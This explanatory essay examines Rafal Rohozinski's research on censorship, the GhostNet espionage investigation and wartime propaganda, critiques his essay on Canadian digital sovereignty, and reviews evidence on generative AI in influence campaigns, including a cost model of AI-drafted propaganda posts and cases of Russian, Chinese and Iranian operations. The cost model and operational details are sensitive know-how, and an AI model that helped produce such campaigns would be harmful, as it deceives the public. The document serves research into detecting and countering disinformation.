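# Rafal Rohozinski on AI-enabled disinformation and information operations

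## Rohozinski's field research on information conflict

Rafal Rohozinski is a Canadian security researcher who studies how governments and armed groups use the internet against their opponents. He founded the SecDev Group, a consultancy on digital and geopolitical risk, and is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, according to the World Bank's profile *Rafal Rohozinski*. Earlier, he worked in the field for more than 17 years for the United Nations and other agencies, in 37 countries across the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and Africa, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Rafal Rohozinski's Homepage*. He also directed a research group on networks at the University of Cambridge. He became known for his research on censorship, espionage and wartime propaganda long before his 2025 essay on digital sovereignty.

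An information operation is an organised effort to shape what a population or an adversary believes or does by controlling, spreading or distorting information. An influence campaign is an information operation aimed at public opinion, often through accounts or outlets that hide who is behind them. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, although UN Sri Lanka (2025) cautions that no definition is universally accepted. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. Synthetic media are images, sound or video that AI has made or altered, including deepfakes of real people. A recommendation algorithm selects which posts a platform shows to each user.

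Rohozinski did most of his published field research before useful generative AI existed, so it concerns how people organise information operations and how outsiders can detect them.

### Two monitoring projects

The OpenNet Initiative set out in 2002 to identify which governments blocked which parts of the internet. Its partners were the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, Harvard's Berkman Center, the Oxford Internet Institute and Rohozinski's group at Cambridge, which SecDev later replaced. Rohozinski led the research teams in Eurasia and was one of four principal investigators, alongside Ronald Deibert of the Citizen Lab, John Palfrey and Jonathan Zittrain. The project combined technical tests for blocked sites with a network of investigators in the countries it studied. It graded each country on a scale from no evidence of filtering to pervasive filtering.

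Deibert and Rohozinski also founded a sister project, the Information Warfare Monitor, to study espionage, surveillance and attacks on computer networks. It began in 2002 or 2003 (its closing summary gives both years) and closed in January 2012. A MacArthur Foundation grant, SecDev staff and software donated by the data-analysis company Palantir supported the work. Investigators interviewed people and collected data at the victims' offices, and used what they called technical scouting to follow leads from those offices into the attackers' servers. In 2008 they found that Skype's Chinese partner was logging millions of users' records. In 2010 they documented Koobface, a criminal network of hijacked computers that had earned its operators more than two million US dollars in a year.

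### GhostNet

The Information Warfare Monitor's best-known case started with persistent allegations that confidential information was leaking from Tibetan exile organisations. Its report, *Tracking GhostNet* (2009), describes the investigation, which ran from June 2008 to March 2009. In the first months, a field team led by Greg Walton worked in Dharamsala, the seat of the Tibetan government-in-exile in India, and at Tibetan missions in London, Brussels and New York. The team interviewed staff and installed a program that recorded all traffic entering and leaving selected computers. In the Dalai Lama's private office, the team had time to examine only one of 23 computers, which they chose with the staff's help as a likely victim. That computer was communicating with servers the attackers controlled.

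The infections usually arrived by email. One message from July 2008 appeared to come from a Free Tibet campaign and carried a Word document about identity booklets for exiles. The document opened normally while hidden code installed a Trojan, a program that gives an outsider access to the machine. Only 11 of 34 antivirus products recognised it. The Trojan then connected to a control server and waited for instructions. The attackers could have it download gh0st RAT, a tool that let them search files, record keystrokes and switch on the camera or microphone.

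From December 2008, researchers at the Citizen Lab analysed the captured traffic and traced it to four control servers. The attackers had not secured the web pages they used to run these servers, so the researchers were able to watch the pages for two weeks and compile a list of 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. They labelled 397 of these high-value targets, including machines in foreign ministries and embassies. That is 30.7 per cent of the total, which agrees with the "close to 30%" in the report's summary, although one passage of the report gives 26.7 per cent. The researchers marked their confidence as low when they had only the name an owner had given a computer to identify it.

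They also declined to name a culprit. The choice of targets and the internet addresses on Hainan Island, home to a Chinese signals intelligence facility, pointed towards the Chinese state. But the investigators could not rule out criminals selling data, patriotic hackers acting on their own, another state working through Chinese machines, or coincidence. The Citizen Lab's summary of *Tracking GhostNet* (2009) calls the evidence against China circumstantial. Two later biographies make claims that the 2009 report does not support. In his World Economic Forum profile, Rohozinski writes that the report "documented the first state-sponsored cyber-espionage network", and the CYBERSEC Forum's *Rafal Rohozinski (online)* calls GhostNet the first documented Chinese one.

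Accounts of who deserves credit also differ. SecDev's company history calls GhostNet a "SecDev-led inquiry", while Deibert's announcement for the Citizen Lab presents the Monitor as a joint project of the two institutions. The acknowledgements in the 2009 report support the joint version. Walton, who coordinated the fieldwork, was both a SecDev associate and a Citizen Lab fellow. Nart Villeneuve, who found and explored the control servers, was also a Citizen Lab fellow, and was chief technology officer of Psiphon, which made software for getting around censorship. SecDev can fairly claim a leading part in the fieldwork, but a claim of sole leadership is hard to sustain because analysis at the Citizen Lab revealed the network's extent and some staff belonged to both sides. SecDev's history also gives 2013 as the end of both monitoring projects, although the Monitor closed in 2012 and the OpenNet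 partners continued until 2014.

GhostNet was an espionage operation that collected information in secret. Nothing in the evidence suggests that its operators tried to change anyone's mind, so the case has no bearing on how propaganda persuades. It does show how investigators can trace a covert network from its victims back to its infrastructure, and that even very good access may reveal little about the sponsor.

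### From blocking to discrediting

Rohozinski's research relevant to propaganda grew out of a puzzle in the OpenNet data. Most governments of the former Soviet Union were authoritarian or becoming so, yet the project's tests found systematic national filtering only in Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Deibert and Rohozinski (2010) argued in *Control and Subversion in Russian Cyberspace* that the other governments controlled information in ways the tests could not detect. These governments had learned from the "colour revolutions" in Ukraine, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan that the internet could help bring down a regime. Failed opposition movements in Belarus and Azerbaijan suggested to them that disruption, intimidation and disinformation could break up a movement that relied on the internet.

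The chapter sorts controls into three "generations", which can operate side by side:

| Generation | What the state does | Example in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| First | Blocks sites outright and polices internet cafés | Uzbekistan's security service sends block lists to internet providers |
| Second | Creates legal grounds and technical means to cut access at chosen moments | Belarus interrupts internet and text messaging around the 2006 election |
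| Third | Competes with opponents through surveillance and information campaigns | "Internet Brigades" post propaganda and compromising material about critics |

Those who cut access to a site at a chosen moment can deny doing so. During Russia's 2008 presidential election, several large providers made Kompromat.ru, a site that published documents about official corruption, unreachable. Service later returned, and the blocking was explained as an accident. Information campaigns go further by trying to "overwhelm, discredit, or demoralize" the people behind an opponent's site while leaving the site online. Deibert and Rohozinski describe mass posting on blogs, participation in online polls and the publication of critics' personal details. They also connect these campaigns to physical force. In one documented case, false information from pro-government forces in Russia led opposition supporters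 into an ambush, where several were severely beaten.

The evidence is thinnest for the information campaigns. OpenNet teams monitored the 2005 elections in Kyrgyzstan and the 2006 election in Belarus, and obtained what Deibert and Rohozinski call the first technically verified results showing political tampering with the Russian-language internet. For the campaigns, they rely on field partners, "numerous accounts" of disruption and press reports. They acknowledge that such operations are hard to document because their designers mean to conceal the state's role. When thousands of Chinese bloggers defended their government around the 2008 Olympics, the two could not tell whether officials had organised the posts, encouraged them or merely benefited. Nobody measured whether readers changed their views. The chapter makes a good case that governments and their supporters were using these tactics,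 but it does not establish how widely they were used or how well they persuaded people.

Deibert and Rohozinski report that none of the six less authoritarian countries applied first-generation controls, but this result also depends partly on how they classify controls. Armenia filtered YouTube during unrest in 2008, and Georgia ordered providers to block Russian media during that year's war. Both count as second-generation because they were justified by an emergency, though the effect on users was the same as ordinary blocking. The Georgian order backfired when some people in Tbilisi took the missing sites as a sign that Russian troops were about to enter the capital.

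Deibert and Rohozinski expected these methods to spread beyond the region. In the opening chapter of the same book, they wrote that the anomalies their earlier tests had missed turned out to be "emerging norms". *Access Controlled* (Deibert, Palfrey and colleagues, 2010), which contains both chapters, extended the analysis to democracies, where surveillance and filtering were also growing. A companion forecast, that outright blocking would become rare outside a few kinds of content, looks much weaker. SecDev's cybersecurity affiliate later built a censorship-monitoring system that the BBC and other broadcasters use for their services in China, Iran and Syria.

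### Information as a weapon

The US military was also interested in this subject, but it wanted to know how to win. In January 2008 the US Army War College held a three-day workshop at Carlisle Barracks in collaboration with SecDev. In *Bullets and Blogs* on the defence blog MountainRunner, a participant recalled it as one of the best events he had attended. Rohozinski and SecDev co-founder Deirdre Collings wrote up the discussions among officers, diplomats, intelligence officials and academics in a report also titled *Bullets and Blogs* (Collings and Rohozinski, 2009). The report carries a notice that it presents the participants' views and not necessarily those of Collings and Rohozinski, so most of its recommendations are poor evidence of what Rohozinski himself believed. The foreword is better evidence, because he signed it with Dennis Murphy of the War College.

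In that foreword the two argue that Hezbollah, outmatched in its 2006 war with Israel, shifted the contest to information. They write that it used small military successes to produce political effects far beyond their military value, and that these effects eventually forced Israel to stop before reaching its stated aims.

The attack on the Israeli warship Hanit is the main illustration. Hezbollah fired two missiles, one of which hit the ship and killed four of its crew. Hezbollah's television station, Al-Manar, broadcast the operation live, and Al-Jazeera carried the footage within 15 minutes. The Israeli military took 24 hours to confirm the strike. Doctored pictures of the ship exploding and sinking later circulated online, although the damage was fairly minor. The propaganda exaggerated a true event, and much of its credibility came from Hezbollah having reported the hit first.

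A second case comes from Iraq, where American and Iraqi special forces fought a Shia militia in March 2006, killed 16 or 17 of its men and freed a hostage. After they left, someone moved the bodies and removed the weapons to make it look as if the dead had been praying, then posted photographs with a statement accusing the Americans of a massacre in a mosque. This took about 45 minutes. Within hours the US Army had pictures that contradicted the story, but it took about three days to release them, and an investigation kept the unit out of action for about a month.

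The participants concluded from such cases that armed forces should give up on controlling information and instead take part in public argument quickly and continuously. They wanted officers close to events to have authority to speak and to declassify evidence. One senior officer described a march in Iraq that organisers had billed as a million strong but drew at most 10,000 people. The command assigned two officers solely to declassification, which got its aerial video to reporters in about three hours instead of the usual three to five days. The participants were sceptical of shutting down hostile media, since copies reappear elsewhere, but they valued temporary disruption.

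These cases are good evidence that speed matters to news coverage and military decisions, but weaker evidence about its effect on belief. In the Iraqi case, the measurable damage came from the Army's own investigation, and nobody surveyed the audience. For Lebanon, Collings and Rohozinski cite an Israeli government acknowledgement that images of bombed civilian areas eroded international support. But those images showed real destruction, and a stalemate on the ground was also putting pressure on Israel. The claim that information effects forced the end of the war is an interpretation that cannot be tested with the case material.

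### SecDev's monitoring and its clients

SecDev turned this experience into a business. According to its history, the firm set up a data science and AI team in 2017, and by 2021 it had combined generative AI methods with open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. It works with the United Nations Development Programme to monitor digital harms and violent extremism in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, the Maldives, Central Asia and Yemen. SecDev says these programmes have had a significant impact but gives no figures.

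Monitoring of this general kind produces counts. UN Sri Lanka, for instance, recorded 310 cases of harmful online speech in January 2025, up from 208 the month before, and warned that the true number could be higher because monitoring capacity was limited. Officials can use such counts to detect a surge, in this case one involving rumours about a virus and hostility to Rohingya refugees, but not to determine how many readers believed what they saw.

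Besides working for the UN, SecDev developed open-source intelligence tools for US Special Operations Command and the US Marine Corps Information Operations Centre, and supplied intelligence products on Libya and the Trans-Sahel region to the American and British defence ministries. It has also worked for Canada's foreign affairs and public safety ministries, and advised Facebook and TikTok on reducing harm from violent extremist groups on their platforms. Rohozinski also lists himself as a board member of the Canadian Association of Defence and Security Industries.

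Rohozinski has worked alongside exiles whose computers were infected, researchers testing censorship, and officers who plan information operations. Few commentators have seen such operations from so many sides. That experience makes him more credible on tactics, hidden sponsors and the limits of remote measurement than on how far audiences are persuaded, which his field research did not measure. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. His companies sell monitoring, cybersecurity and advice to governments and platforms, and they stand to gain when those buyers take digital threats seriously and spend more on countering them.

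## His argument on AI, platforms and democratic debate

Rohozinski set out his policy argument in *Canada's Digital Crossroads* (2025), a short essay that SecDev published after a symposium on digital sovereignty organised by McGill University. Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to make its own decisions about the data, networks and online services its people rely on. Rohozinski thinks Canada needs it but cannot get it through regulation alone or by building everything at home. He proposes "digital citizenship" for public debate and "intelligent interdependence" for infrastructure.

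### Influencers and accountability

Rohozinski objects that influencers on X and Facebook monopolise public debate without answering to the communities they affect. He calls the platforms a "rule-free environment" and wants to "re-intermediate" the relationship between people and their media, which seems to mean putting accountable institutions back between them. He warns that Canadians otherwise risk losing the capacity for accountable debate while their information space fragments under foreign control.

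Rohozinski uses the term "digital citizenship" for online rights and responsibilities that a community sets for itself and that remain accountable to it. He starts with parents, who he says should take as much interest in their children's online lives as in their safety at school. Companies should adopt the same attitude, and eventually so should citizens as a whole. People who disagree with the rules would still follow them but could challenge them through elections and the courts. The same rules would cover private media and the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster.

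"Rule-free" is an overstatement. Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) point out in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* that large platforms have for years used machine learning to find and neutralise manipulative content, and that they govern their users through a contract. Rohozinski's complaint would be stronger if he said that the owners of X and Facebook write the rules and Canadians have no vote on them. He gives no cases or audience figures to show that influencers dominate Canadian debate. He also leaves out recommendation algorithms, and he does not say whether he wants a law on what influencers may do or a quite different one on how platforms rank posts.

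### The "brutalist web"

Rohozinski considers complete national control of internet infrastructure a "non-starter" because its builders designed fibre-optic cables, satellite links and cloud services for connectivity and efficiency. He worries that one government can use another's dependence on this infrastructure to coerce it, which he calls the "brutalist web". He gives two examples. One is the reported use of satellite communications and imagery as leverage in disputes between President Trump and President Zelensky of Ukraine, though he does not identify the reports. The other involves the International Criminal Court (ICC). He writes that the United States disagreed with a judgment and cut off the court's email and other Microsoft services.

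Microsoft gives a narrower account of the ICC case. In a statement to Danish media, it confirmed the "disconnection" of one sanctioned official, chief prosecutor Karim Khan, but said that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. The Associated Press had reported that Microsoft blocked Khan's account because of Trump's sanctions, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists but would not explain how Khan had lost access, and the court declined to comment.

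Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, then told the British House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft". Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It returned to its earlier statement that it had been in contact with the court throughout. It is therefore still unclear who disconnected Khan.

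Rohozinski overstates the case, since one official lost an account and the court kept its services. But his main point holds, because an American sanction led to the chief prosecutor of an international court losing his email, which Microsoft does not dispute. Heise online also reports that Microsoft's lawyers have since concluded that customers must decide for themselves which employees get access. That would make this kind of pressure harder to apply, if the US government accepts the lawyers' reading.

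British MPs raised the same worry in February 2026. At a hearing of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, Charlie Maynard asked whether Britain should be concerned about how deeply Microsoft is embedded in its government (*UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Milward replied that the company's infrastructure in Britain "is not on wheels" and that its data centres would stay. This is reassuring about investment, but a foreign order can still cut off a user of a data centre that stays in Britain.

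### The figures behind the argument

To show how exposed Canada is, Rohozinski writes that between 64 and 70 per cent of its internet traffic passes through American territory and that more than 80 per cent of its businesses rely on foreign-owned cloud providers. He gives no source for either figure. The traffic figure is also hard to interpret because it could count messages between Canadians that detour through the United States, Canadians' visits to American websites, or both. Building more Canadian cables could prevent only the detours. The cloud figure is at least plausible. Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure* also says that most Canadian businesses and startups depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing capacity, but gives no percentage.

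He also writes, again without a source, that Canada hosts 10 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers, the second-highest concentration anywhere. Even if this is right, having researchers does not automatically give a country bargaining power. Jaxson Khan, a senior fellow at the University of Toronto's Munk School, said in August 2026 that Canada should probably have commercialised its early lead in AI research more than any other middle power, but "we haven't done so" (Lowey 2026, *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*).

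Rohozinski describes a federal computing strategy worth 2 billion Canadian dollars, with 1 billion for Canadian-owned supercomputing and 300 million to support small and medium-sized firms. The OECD lists the same total, with up to 705 million for a publicly owned supercomputer and up to 700 million for private-sector data centres. Rohozinski does not mention the data-centre money, which is about a third of the programme. Subtracting it and the 300 million from the total leaves exactly 1 billion, so his supercomputing figure probably covers the publicly owned supercomputer and some other public computing.

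### Intelligent interdependence

Intelligent interdependence means controlling a minimum set of critical digital capabilities and relying on partners for the rest. Canada would keep control where foreign dependence poses an "existential" risk and accept dependence where global integration makes the economy more competitive. Canada's strengths in AI research, clean energy and stable institutions would then let it deal with other countries as an equal.

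Lowey reported in August 2026 that many advocates of AI sovereignty want Canada to give up American technology and rebuild its own. Rohozinski rejects that course, and the government's stated aim is closer to his position. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, describes the goal as "sovereignty, not solitude", according to the consultancy Deloitte. Lowey (2026) reported in *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada* that Khan and his Munk School colleague Sean Mullin also consider full AI sovereignty out of reach because the supply chain is global. Anyone who accepts some dependence still has to decide what belongs in the minimum set, and Rohozinski does not list its contents.

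He also chooses them by how dangerous it would be to depend on foreigners and whether Canada has a natural advantage. These criteria can conflict. By his own figures, Canada is most exposed in cloud services and internet routing, but he calls fully replacing those dependencies impossible and puts his hopes in AI, where he thinks the country is strong. The plan therefore relies on using strength in AI as bargaining power to discourage Washington from exploiting Canada's weakness elsewhere, but he does not explain what Canada could offer or withhold to achieve this.

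Rohozinski credits the term to the Canadian AI Sovereignty and Innovation Cluster, which he co-chairs, according to the biography beneath the essay. Because of this connection, which he discloses, the cluster's support for the policy does not independently confirm his judgement.

### What he does not say about AI

In the essay, Rohozinski mentions AI only as something Canada should be good at, referring to researchers, supercomputers and a growing market. He does not discuss deepfakes or automated propaganda there, or claim that generative AI makes influence campaigns cheaper or larger. His warning about public debate concerns human influencers on foreign platforms. His profile in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, contains no argument about AI either.

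Others close to his field have made that argument, and it could easily be misattributed to him. CIGI, where he is a senior fellow, published Pauwels's paper *Preparing for Next-Generation Information Warfare with Generative AI* (2024). In February 2025 it released the policy brief *Generative AI, Democracy and Human Rights*, which predicts that generative AI will give disinformation a larger role in elections. Publication by CIGI does not commit its fellows to these views.

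The same caution applies to evidence in Parliament. On 3 November 2025 the Senate Committee on National Security, Defence and Veterans Affairs heard three witnesses on Russian disinformation, and Rohozinski was not among them. Its *Evidence* (2025) records Jānis Sārts, who directs a NATO-accredited centre on strategic communications, predicting that most online content during Canada's next election will be synthetic. Anayit Khoperiya, of Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, described Russian deepfakes about Ukrainian soldiers surrendering and AI-written comments flooding online discussion. Edward Lucas of the Center for European Policy Analysis wanted institutions to sign their videos cryptographically so viewers could check where they came from. All three were more specific about AI than Rohozinski is in his essay.

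### Enforcing rules on a foreign platform

Digital citizenship needs someone to write the rules and make platforms such as X and Facebook follow them, though Rohozinski writes that it "doesn't start in the House of Commons". Families and companies can change their own habits, but a parent cannot change how a platform ranks posts, and an influencer who ignores voluntary rules loses little. Binding rules would eventually have to come from legislators, and the elections and courts he relies on for dissent are also state institutions.

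Canada has already found this difficult. In 2023 Meta began blocking news links on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under the Online News Act. Canadian users then saw less professional journalism on those platforms, the opposite of what Rohozinski wants. In March 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, listed Canada's digital rules, its proposed regulations and its sovereign computing initiative as trade barriers, according to the Canadian bank RBC. Greer has said that all options are open on the future of the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Both halves of Rohozinski's programme could therefore bring retaliation from the country Canada depends on most.

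The European Union has more influence over platforms than Canada does. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks, including political disinformation. That threshold is higher than Canada's population. Sārts told the Senate committee that a government like those under discussion could not persuade some AI companies alone, but that governments acting together might. He also advised Canada against copying Europe's extensive regulation, which he fears stifles innovation.

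Joint action would suit Rohozinski's preference for partnership, but it would make it harder to keep rules accountable to the local community, as he requires. Canadian voters would have less power to change a rule that many governments had negotiated. He proposes interdependence for infrastructure but does not consider it for platform rules, where Canada may need it more.

It can also be hard to tell which community an influencer belongs to. Tenet Media, a company with Canadian owners, paid a network of influencers. Padalko and Fitz-Gerald recount in *Canada Needs Advanced Monitoring to Combat Disinformation* that the US Department of Justice charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with financing the company. The owners received about 10 million dollars. Local accountability would not have been enough here, because the foreign money was hidden and the charges came from American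 prosecutors. A rule requiring influencers to disclose who pays them would address the problem more directly than a general appeal to citizenship.

### Ownership and legal control

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, disputes the idea that spending on infrastructure can secure sovereignty. In *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty*, he argues that keeping data in Canada gives little assurance that Canadian law will control it. Under the US CLOUD Act, American courts can order a company with enough links to the United States to disclose data held anywhere in the world.

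This creates the catch in his title. A small Canadian provider may have no American presence, but it lacks the resources to build a strong alternative to the large cloud companies. A large telecom company has more resources, but its American business exposes it to the same court orders as Google or Microsoft. Canada also uses this kind of jurisdiction. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police demanded data from the French provider OVHcloud, and a Canadian judge upheld the demand because the company operated in Canada.

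Geist would start with modern privacy legislation that carries serious penalties and could also serve as a blocking statute. A company facing an American order could then show that obeying it would mean heavy punishment in Canada, which might persuade the American court to narrow its demand. The court could still insist, but the proposal deals with the legal problem directly.

Rohozinski's rejection of self-sufficiency answers only part of this. He and Geist agree that Canada cannot replace its foreign providers, and Rohozinski never claims that Canadian servers would be immune from American courts. Yet he treats Canadian-owned computing as a foundation of strategic autonomy and proposes no legal protection for the data on it. A domestic supercomputer could help Canada keep working if an American company withdrew its services, as he fears one might after the ICC case. It would offer much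 less protection against an order to hand over data if its operator did business in the United States.

Lawrence Zhang, head of policy at the Centre for Canadian Innovation and Competitiveness, thinks "sovereignty" has become a label for several unrelated problems. At the webinar that Lowey reported on in August 2026, he listed data security, keeping systems running, legal jurisdiction, domestic ownership and industrial policy, and said that they do not all have the same solution. Rohozinski also treats public debate as a sovereignty problem. More computing power would give Canada no say over what X shows its users, so even if intelligent interdependence succeeded completely, it would not address Rohozinski's complaint about influencers.

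Khan suggested a cheaper approach at the same event. Companies in France and Germany use Microsoft and Google technology under local rules meant to keep it within national jurisdiction, and Canada could reserve domestically owned systems for national security data. Like Rohozinski, he sees freedom from coercion as the real test of sovereignty. Graeme Harrison, who runs a Canadian data-centre company, was more cynical, saying that firms now seeking federal money had lobbied for the sovereignty debate, though he did not name Rohozinski's cluster. Harrison thought the 2.3 billion dollars in the government's newer AI strategy was far too little to make a difference, and compared it with a single 85-billion-dollar funding round at the AI company Anthropic.

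### Monitoring and its risks

Halyna Padalko and Ann Fitz-Gerald, writing for CIGI, want the government to act against disinformation more directly. They propose a permanent system that would map platforms likely to carry disinformation, track how narratives change and test which counter-messages work. They recommend using commercial marketing techniques and point to AI companies such as OpenMinds that already analyse online information. Like Rohozinski, they want to strengthen Canadian media, and also to teach people to assess what they read. Their proposal is more practical than digital citizenship because a government could start on it without the platforms' consent.

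Padalko and Fitz-Gerald's evidence shows exposure more than persuasion. A survey found that about a quarter of Canadians had heard of Tenet's influencers, and nearly 500 of 1,952 podcast episodes linked to the company discussed Canada, often in hostile terms. Neither figure shows that anyone changed their mind, yet Padalko and Fitz-Gerald write that Russian outlets have a significant effect on opinion among some groups of Canadians. Their plan to measure the results of counter-messaging is a strength because it could supply some of the missing evidence.

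Lahmann, Custers and Scott explain why such a system could do harm even if it only monitored people. They examine "cognitive warfare", which means attempts to change the attitudes and behaviour of an adversary's whole population through manipulative communication. To recognise a hostile campaign, software has to learn how the campaign differs from ordinary speech, so it needs data on people who have nothing to do with the campaign. It will also make mistakes and may label innocent people as foreign agents. Once it has flagged a post, officials have a reason to act, and they may trust the software more than they should. People who know the state is watching for false claims may also keep quiet unless they are certain they are right.

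Lahmann and colleagues add that many damaging falsehoods start domestically and that foreign states merely amplify them. A system aimed at foreign campaigns would therefore often pick up citizens' own political speech. This is a serious problem for Padalko and Fitz-Gerald, who worry particularly about Telegram and the outlets that Canadians of Russian heritage use. Monitoring those channels would mean monitoring a minority, and they do not say which agency would do it or under what legal authority.

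The three legal scholars accept that the precautionary principle, which allows a state to act against a serious danger before the science is settled, could justify some government measures if they are proportionate and have a basis in law. They suggest allowing AI-assisted intervention in online speech only after a competent authority has declared a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health. At other times, the platforms' own legal duties should suffice. Their argument is based on European law, which does not bind Canada, and much would depend on who may declare a crisis.

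Rohozinski's essay does not call for AI monitoring, so most of this warning does not apply to digital citizenship, and his insistence on courts and elections is consistent with the warning. His aim that the shared rules protect "a common sense of what it means to be Canadian" is more troubling. Under the European human rights law that Lahmann and colleagues discuss, a state cannot restrict speech merely because it is false, or to prevent something as vague as "public harm". National identity is at least as vague, and a government could use it against critics as easily as against foreign propagandists.

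## What observation and experiments show about AI in influence campaigns

People who warn about generative AI in propaganda often claim that it makes influence campaigns cheaper, larger, and more persuasive. Rohozinski makes none of these claims in his essay, and each needs different evidence. Researchers can test the first with a cost model, and counts of posts and websites bear on the second. To test the third, researchers have to measure what people believe before and after they see the propaganda, which they can rarely do with a real campaign.

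### The cost of a post

Suppose a propagandist pays each writer an hourly wage w to write h posts an hour. A post then costs w/h. Now suppose the same people review drafts from a language model instead, at r drafts an hour. If each draft costs g to generate and a share p of the drafts is usable, a published post costs:

(w/r + g)/p

Dividing by p spreads the cost of the rejected drafts over the usable ones.

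These figures are illustrative. If a writer earns $10 an hour and produces five posts an hour, each post costs $2.00. If a reviewer on the same wage checks 50 AI drafts an hour and each draft costs one cent to generate, the total cost is 21 cents per draft. If half the drafts are usable, each published post costs $0.42, which is 79 per cent less than a human-written one. AI is cheaper as long as more than 10.5 per cent of the drafts are usable.

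The saving depends heavily on how fast people can review:

| Drafts reviewed per hour | Cost per published post if half the drafts are usable | Usable share above which AI pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.42 | 10.5% |
| 20 | $1.02 | 25.5% |
| 10 | $2.02 | 50.5% |

Cheaper models would hardly change these results, because wages make up nearly all of the cost.

Micah Musser made an early version of this argument in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). From job adverts and press reports about Russian propaganda firms, Musser estimated wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post would therefore cost $0.06 to $1.91, or $0.44 on average. Musser assumed that reviewing a draft is two to ten times as fast as writing a post. On those assumptions, AI saves money once about a quarter of its drafts are usable, and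 a highly reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70 per cent. The illustrative saving is larger because it uses the fastest review speed in Musser's range.

At the bottom of that range, where a post costs six cents, a campaign of 100,000 posts cannot save more than $6,000 on writing. Musser also left out the cost of running fake accounts and getting posts in front of readers, which can exceed the cost of writing. If writing took up a fifth of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost by 79 per cent would reduce the total by only about 16 per cent.

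Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the usable share of drafts is probably higher now. But even if every draft were usable, a reviewer would still have to read it. The largest remaining saving comes from publishing every draft without review, which would bring the illustrative cost down to one cent. Musser expected most campaigns to keep human reviewers because quality matters to them, but thought that a campaign meant only to distract people might do without them. The calculation is strong evidence that AI lowers writing costs, but it cannot show what any particular campaign saved, because Musser had no propagandist's financial records.

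### Volume and quality

Operators who save money on writing may publish more, or they may spend less. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), Dina Sadek and Margot Fulde-Hardy of Graphika, a company that investigates influence campaigns, examined who was behind nine known campaigns, how they operated and what they published. They concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but the quality stayed low and few real users engaged with the content.

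One of the nine, the Russia-linked CopyCop, uses language models to plagiarise, translate and rewrite news articles. It set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them posing as media outlets or political bodies in the United States, France and Canada. Its operators sometimes left their AI prompts in the published text, which suggests nobody reviewed it carefully. A network probably based in China, which Graphika named Falsos Amigos, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to pass off Chinese state television reports as its own, though some of its images still carried the broadcaster's logo.

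Audience figures are harder to interpret because a campaign can do well on views or visibility and badly on engagement. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had produced more than 4,500 videos by 2023 and collected 120 million views, yet Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write that it failed to win organic engagement, meaning reactions from real users. CopyCop's posts also drew minimal engagement, although the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference said the operation had very high visibility.

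Sadek and Fulde-Hardy studied nine campaigns that researchers had already exposed, a sample they call representative. Operators who edit their text carefully and hide their tracks are less likely to appear in such a sample, so it probably makes AI propaganda look cruder than it is. The case histories also cannot show how much the same operators would have published without AI.

The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and false footage soon flooded social media. For Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, Valerie Wirtschafter analysed Community Notes, which volunteers on X write to add context to misleading posts. X displays a note only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful, but it releases data on all notes. Wirtschafter searched them for terms related to AI and found more than 5,000 matching notes from the start of the war, the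 highest level since generative AI became widely available. Such notes made up 1.5 per cent of the total around the 2024 US election and 7 to 8 per cent in the two months before the analysis.

A note that mentions AI is an accusation, and Wirtschafter warns that the post may be genuine. The search terms also included "bot", "Claude" and "Gemini", so the count probably includes some complaints about automated accounts and chatbot errors. Part of the rise could come from users growing more suspicious. Even so, a roughly fivefold increase is hard to explain without a real increase in synthetic media. More than nine in ten notes still did not mention AI.

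The European Digital Media Observatory reported a much higher share for the earlier war between Israel and Iran, in June 2025. It called the 12-day conflict "The First AI War" because generative AI had produced more misinformation than older methods, according to The Cipher Brief's *When deepfakes become doctrine*. The three most popular fake videos together drew more than 100 million views. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also described significantly more AI-generated content than in previous wars.

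The Observatory was describing misinformation about one war, while Wirtschafter's percentage covers notes on every subject that X users argue about, so the figures do not show that AI's share fell from over half in 2025 to 8 per cent in 2026. Both are consistent with a large rise since the war between Israel and Hamas began in 2023, when Wirtschafter says AI content was only a small fraction of the misleading material. Neither figure measures how many viewers believed a fake video was real.

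### How far two recent operations reached

In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned accounts belonging to one Russian and one Iranian operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes both.

The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, Daryna Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Antoniuk does not identify the claims that officials denied.

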